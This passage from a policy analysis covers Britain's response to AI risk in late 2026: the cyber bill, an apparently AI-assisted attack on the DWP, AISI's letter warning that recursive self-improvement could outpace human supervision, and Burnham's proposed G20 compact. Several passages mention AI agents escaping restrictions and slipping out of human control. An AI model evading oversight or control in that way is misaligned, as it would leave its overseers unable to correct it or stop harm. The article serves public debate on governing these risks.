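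The history behind Narayan's comparison supports him on the need for expertise, and AISI had plenty of it in 2026. But the Act of 1833 also gave the factory inspectors a legal right to enter the mills, and AISI had no comparable right over AI companies.

Narayan told the companies to listen to their scientists, investigate unexpected behaviour, and not release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. Sixteen developers had promised something similar at the Seoul summit in 2024. He announced no penalty for companies that ignored him.

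### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

On the same day, the government said it would also explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with some AI risks. According to Downing Street, the bill strengthens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. It also brings data centres and managed IT providers under those rules, requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and increases fines.

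Ministers were considering changes to the bill and the wider rules to protect hospitals and utilities from AI, including from loss of control. They also wanted ways to identify and report near misses, incidents that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Separately, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, were working out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Such an incident could spread faster and further than those governments usually plan for.

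Near-miss reporting would be useful because if an agent escaped its restrictions at one company without doing damage, other companies and AISI could learn from the failure before a worse one happened. But the October announcement only promised to examine the idea and did not say whether the developer of a model or the hospital using it would have to report.

That choice matters because the bill mainly covers organisations that an attacker might target. A duty on a water company can make it more secure, but does not reveal what an unreleased model can do. To replace the frontier AI bill, ministers would have to add duties on developers, including a duty to give AISI access.

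This was a government bill on a related subject, like the one copyright campaigners had used in 2025, so safety campaigners could seek to amend it. Ministers said they were open to changes, but the campaigners would still need to show that their amendments fell within the bill's scope.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On Friday 27 November someone attacked the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits and pensions. The department took services offline as a precaution. Three days later Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons select committees, that payments were continuing and that there was no evidence so far of stolen personal data. According to the official transcript, he said the attack's "speed and nature" indicated that the attackers had used AI tools.

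Burnham ordered an investigation into the cause, an expert-led review to find lessons for the rest of government, and a rapid check of every department's cyber defences. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* noted that nobody had yet established who was responsible. Burnham's claim about AI was therefore an early official judgement that the investigation might revise.

Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He did not give the numbers, so the rise could have been from five reports to six or from 500 to 600. Organisations may also have become better at recognising AI's involvement or more willing to report it, so the increase is a reason for concern but does not measure how much more dangerous AI had become.

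In a modest legislative response to the attack, the government promised an amendment to the cyber bill that would commit it to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services. Without a further change, the rules might not protect the department that had just been attacked, even if they protected a water company.

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and he read parts of the letter to the committee the next day. Byrne (2026) published a transcript of this part of the hearing in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go and whether it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds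 more capable AI without human involvement.

They believed, though with great uncertainty, that if nothing changed AI might improve too quickly for people to keep supervising and controlling it. Part of the reason, according to another passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, was that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and no reliable evidence showed that they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

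Some reports made the letter sound more certain than it was. A Reuters story in The Straits Times attributed to AISI the claim that self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, those are Burnham's words, spoken between two quotations from the letter. The phrase "tipping point" also came from Burnham and his office.

AISI had some measurements to support its concern. It found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Starting from one-hour tasks, AI would reach eight-hour tasks in two years at the slower rate, or tasks of about 28 hours if the length doubled every five months. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and skill at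 cyber tasks is not the same as the ability to do AI research.

If the government was right about the DWP attack, it was a case of misuse, whereas the letter warned mainly about loss of control. Burnham brought the two together in one hearing, and the attack made the letter's warning more urgent politically, but it did not show that AI was close to escaping human control. Better cyber defences would help against misuse but, on their own, would do little about loss of control.

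### Four principles

Burnham called the hearing the start of "a new conversation about AI" and insisted that he did not want to alarm people. He expected large benefits in health research and productivity. He then set out four principles for the countries of the G20 to discuss:

| Principle | What Burnham proposed | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene | What evidence a developer would have to provide |
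| **Transparency** | Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents rapidly | Which incidents count, and how soon companies must report them |
| **Independent verification** | Outside experts check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the laboratories | Who chooses the experts, and whether a company can refuse them or censor their findings |
| **AI for good** | Developers maximise the benefits and keep models away from bad actors | Whether companies could still publish powerful models for anyone to download |

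Independent verification would make the most difference. Sunak had objected in 2023 to companies marking their own homework, but AISI could still examine only what the companies chose to show it. Experts working inside a company could see how it made decisions and what its models did during training. They would have much less effect if the company could edit what they published.

Byrne raised that problem at the hearing. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company used AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the laboratories would accept Burnham's principles. Burnham answered that he had spoken directly to leading figures at the companies, including Anthropic, and that some of them thought governments needed to intervene. Their support is encouraging, but a company that wants governments to act can still oppose a particular rule when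 it sees the text.

Byrne also pointed out that the principles resembled many of those in his committee's report on AI safety, published about a fortnight earlier. Burnham gave the Conservatives some credit too, praising Sunak for establishing AISI, which he called "a global asset".

*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street's press release on Burnham's evidence, announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. Such a committee can settle disputes between departments, and AI policy needed one more after Burnham divided the old technology department among several ministries. The only bill mentioned in the release was the cyber bill. The government asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, so testing would remain voluntary.

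Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, told ITPro that Britain "shouldn't need their permission" and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Such a condition would be simpler than a full licensing system, and Britain could impose it without waiting for the G20. Its weakness is that a company might withdraw from a market of Britain's size.

### The Manchester Compact

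Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. The compact is separate from the "Manchester Principles", a draft framework on copyright and AI prepared for a creative industries summit Burnham convened in the city in October 2026. AISI was to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain would take over the presidency. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

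There are good reasons to seek an international agreement. Narayan pointed out that companies increasingly release capable models openly, so no country can isolate itself from them. Unlike most national laws, an agreement that included the United States and China would cover the countries where most of the leading developers work. Both countries belong to the G20 and signed the Bletchley Declaration.

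But Bletchley also shows how easily countries can agree on principles that require almost nothing of them. Trump's attitude makes a stricter agreement harder, and a text written to win his support might leave out independent verification. Burnham had not said whether the compact would be legally binding or what would happen to a country that broke it.

The timetable is also slow given his own warning, and he acknowledged that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act. A domestic law might not be quicker. The Crime and Policing Act took 14 months to get through Parliament, according to *Westminster ‘must get better at governing for a world with AI’* (Meakin-Durrant, 2026). If ministers introduced a frontier AI bill in January 2027 and it took as long, it would become law in March 2028, four months after the Manchester summit. A short bill with cross-party support could pass much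 faster, but ministers would need a draft first.

That Act also offers a possible answer to the objection that any AI law will quickly become outdated. It gave ministers a power to amend the Online Safety Act to deal with AI chatbots that produce potentially illegal content, without a new bill each time. Powers that let ministers amend Acts of Parliament are known as Henry VIII powers, and a Conservative peer, Lord Davies of Gower, called this one "the mother of all Henry VIII powers". His concern was reasonable, since MPs have less chance to scrutinise changes made this way. Kyle had rejected the copyright amendment in 2025 partly because it left too much to the technology secretary, but a year later Labour had accepted a broad power of that kind for chatbots. It could therefore hardly object in principle to one for frontier models.

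### Parties, Parliament and the public

The opposition parties raised different concerns about AI. In September, Davey asked about national security and whether British testers could see the newest models. The Conservatives' Julia Lopez, then shadow technology secretary, had focused on business in May. She blamed Labour for "regulatory uncertainty" and for energy and employment costs that discouraged technology companies from basing themselves in Britain. Her party had made a similar complaint about uncertainty in 2024.

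The most far-reaching proposal came from a Labour MP. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reported that Alex Sobel had introduced a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and beyond. The bill Labour promised in 2024 would have regulated the most powerful models without trying to stop companies from building stronger ones. Sobel also sat on the committee that questioned Burnham on 30 November.

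Burnham told that committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since July. He was well placed to judge how much attention AI was getting in government, but that is a poor guide to what voters think about. The best test of whether AI now matters more to voters would be to repeat the open question that Ipsos asked in June 2024, when AI did not make the list.

Commentators disagreed about how much credit Burnham deserved. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* collected several views on 2 December. The Financial Times described a "steep" learning curve for a prime minister who had arrived with domestic priorities and had now promised to take personal charge. Tom Ough of UnHerd thought it reflected poorly on Burnham that he had engaged fully only after a cyber-attack and a letter from AISI. Ough is right that the warnings were available earlier,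 since Davey and Jones had raised them in September. But Burnham had made AI a G20 priority that same month, so the events of late November sped up a change that had already begun.

The same day, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of AI-enabled attacks like the one on the DWP. Few voters had noticed any practical effect of the Bletchley summit or AISI's tests, but a minister was now asking them to take precautions themselves.
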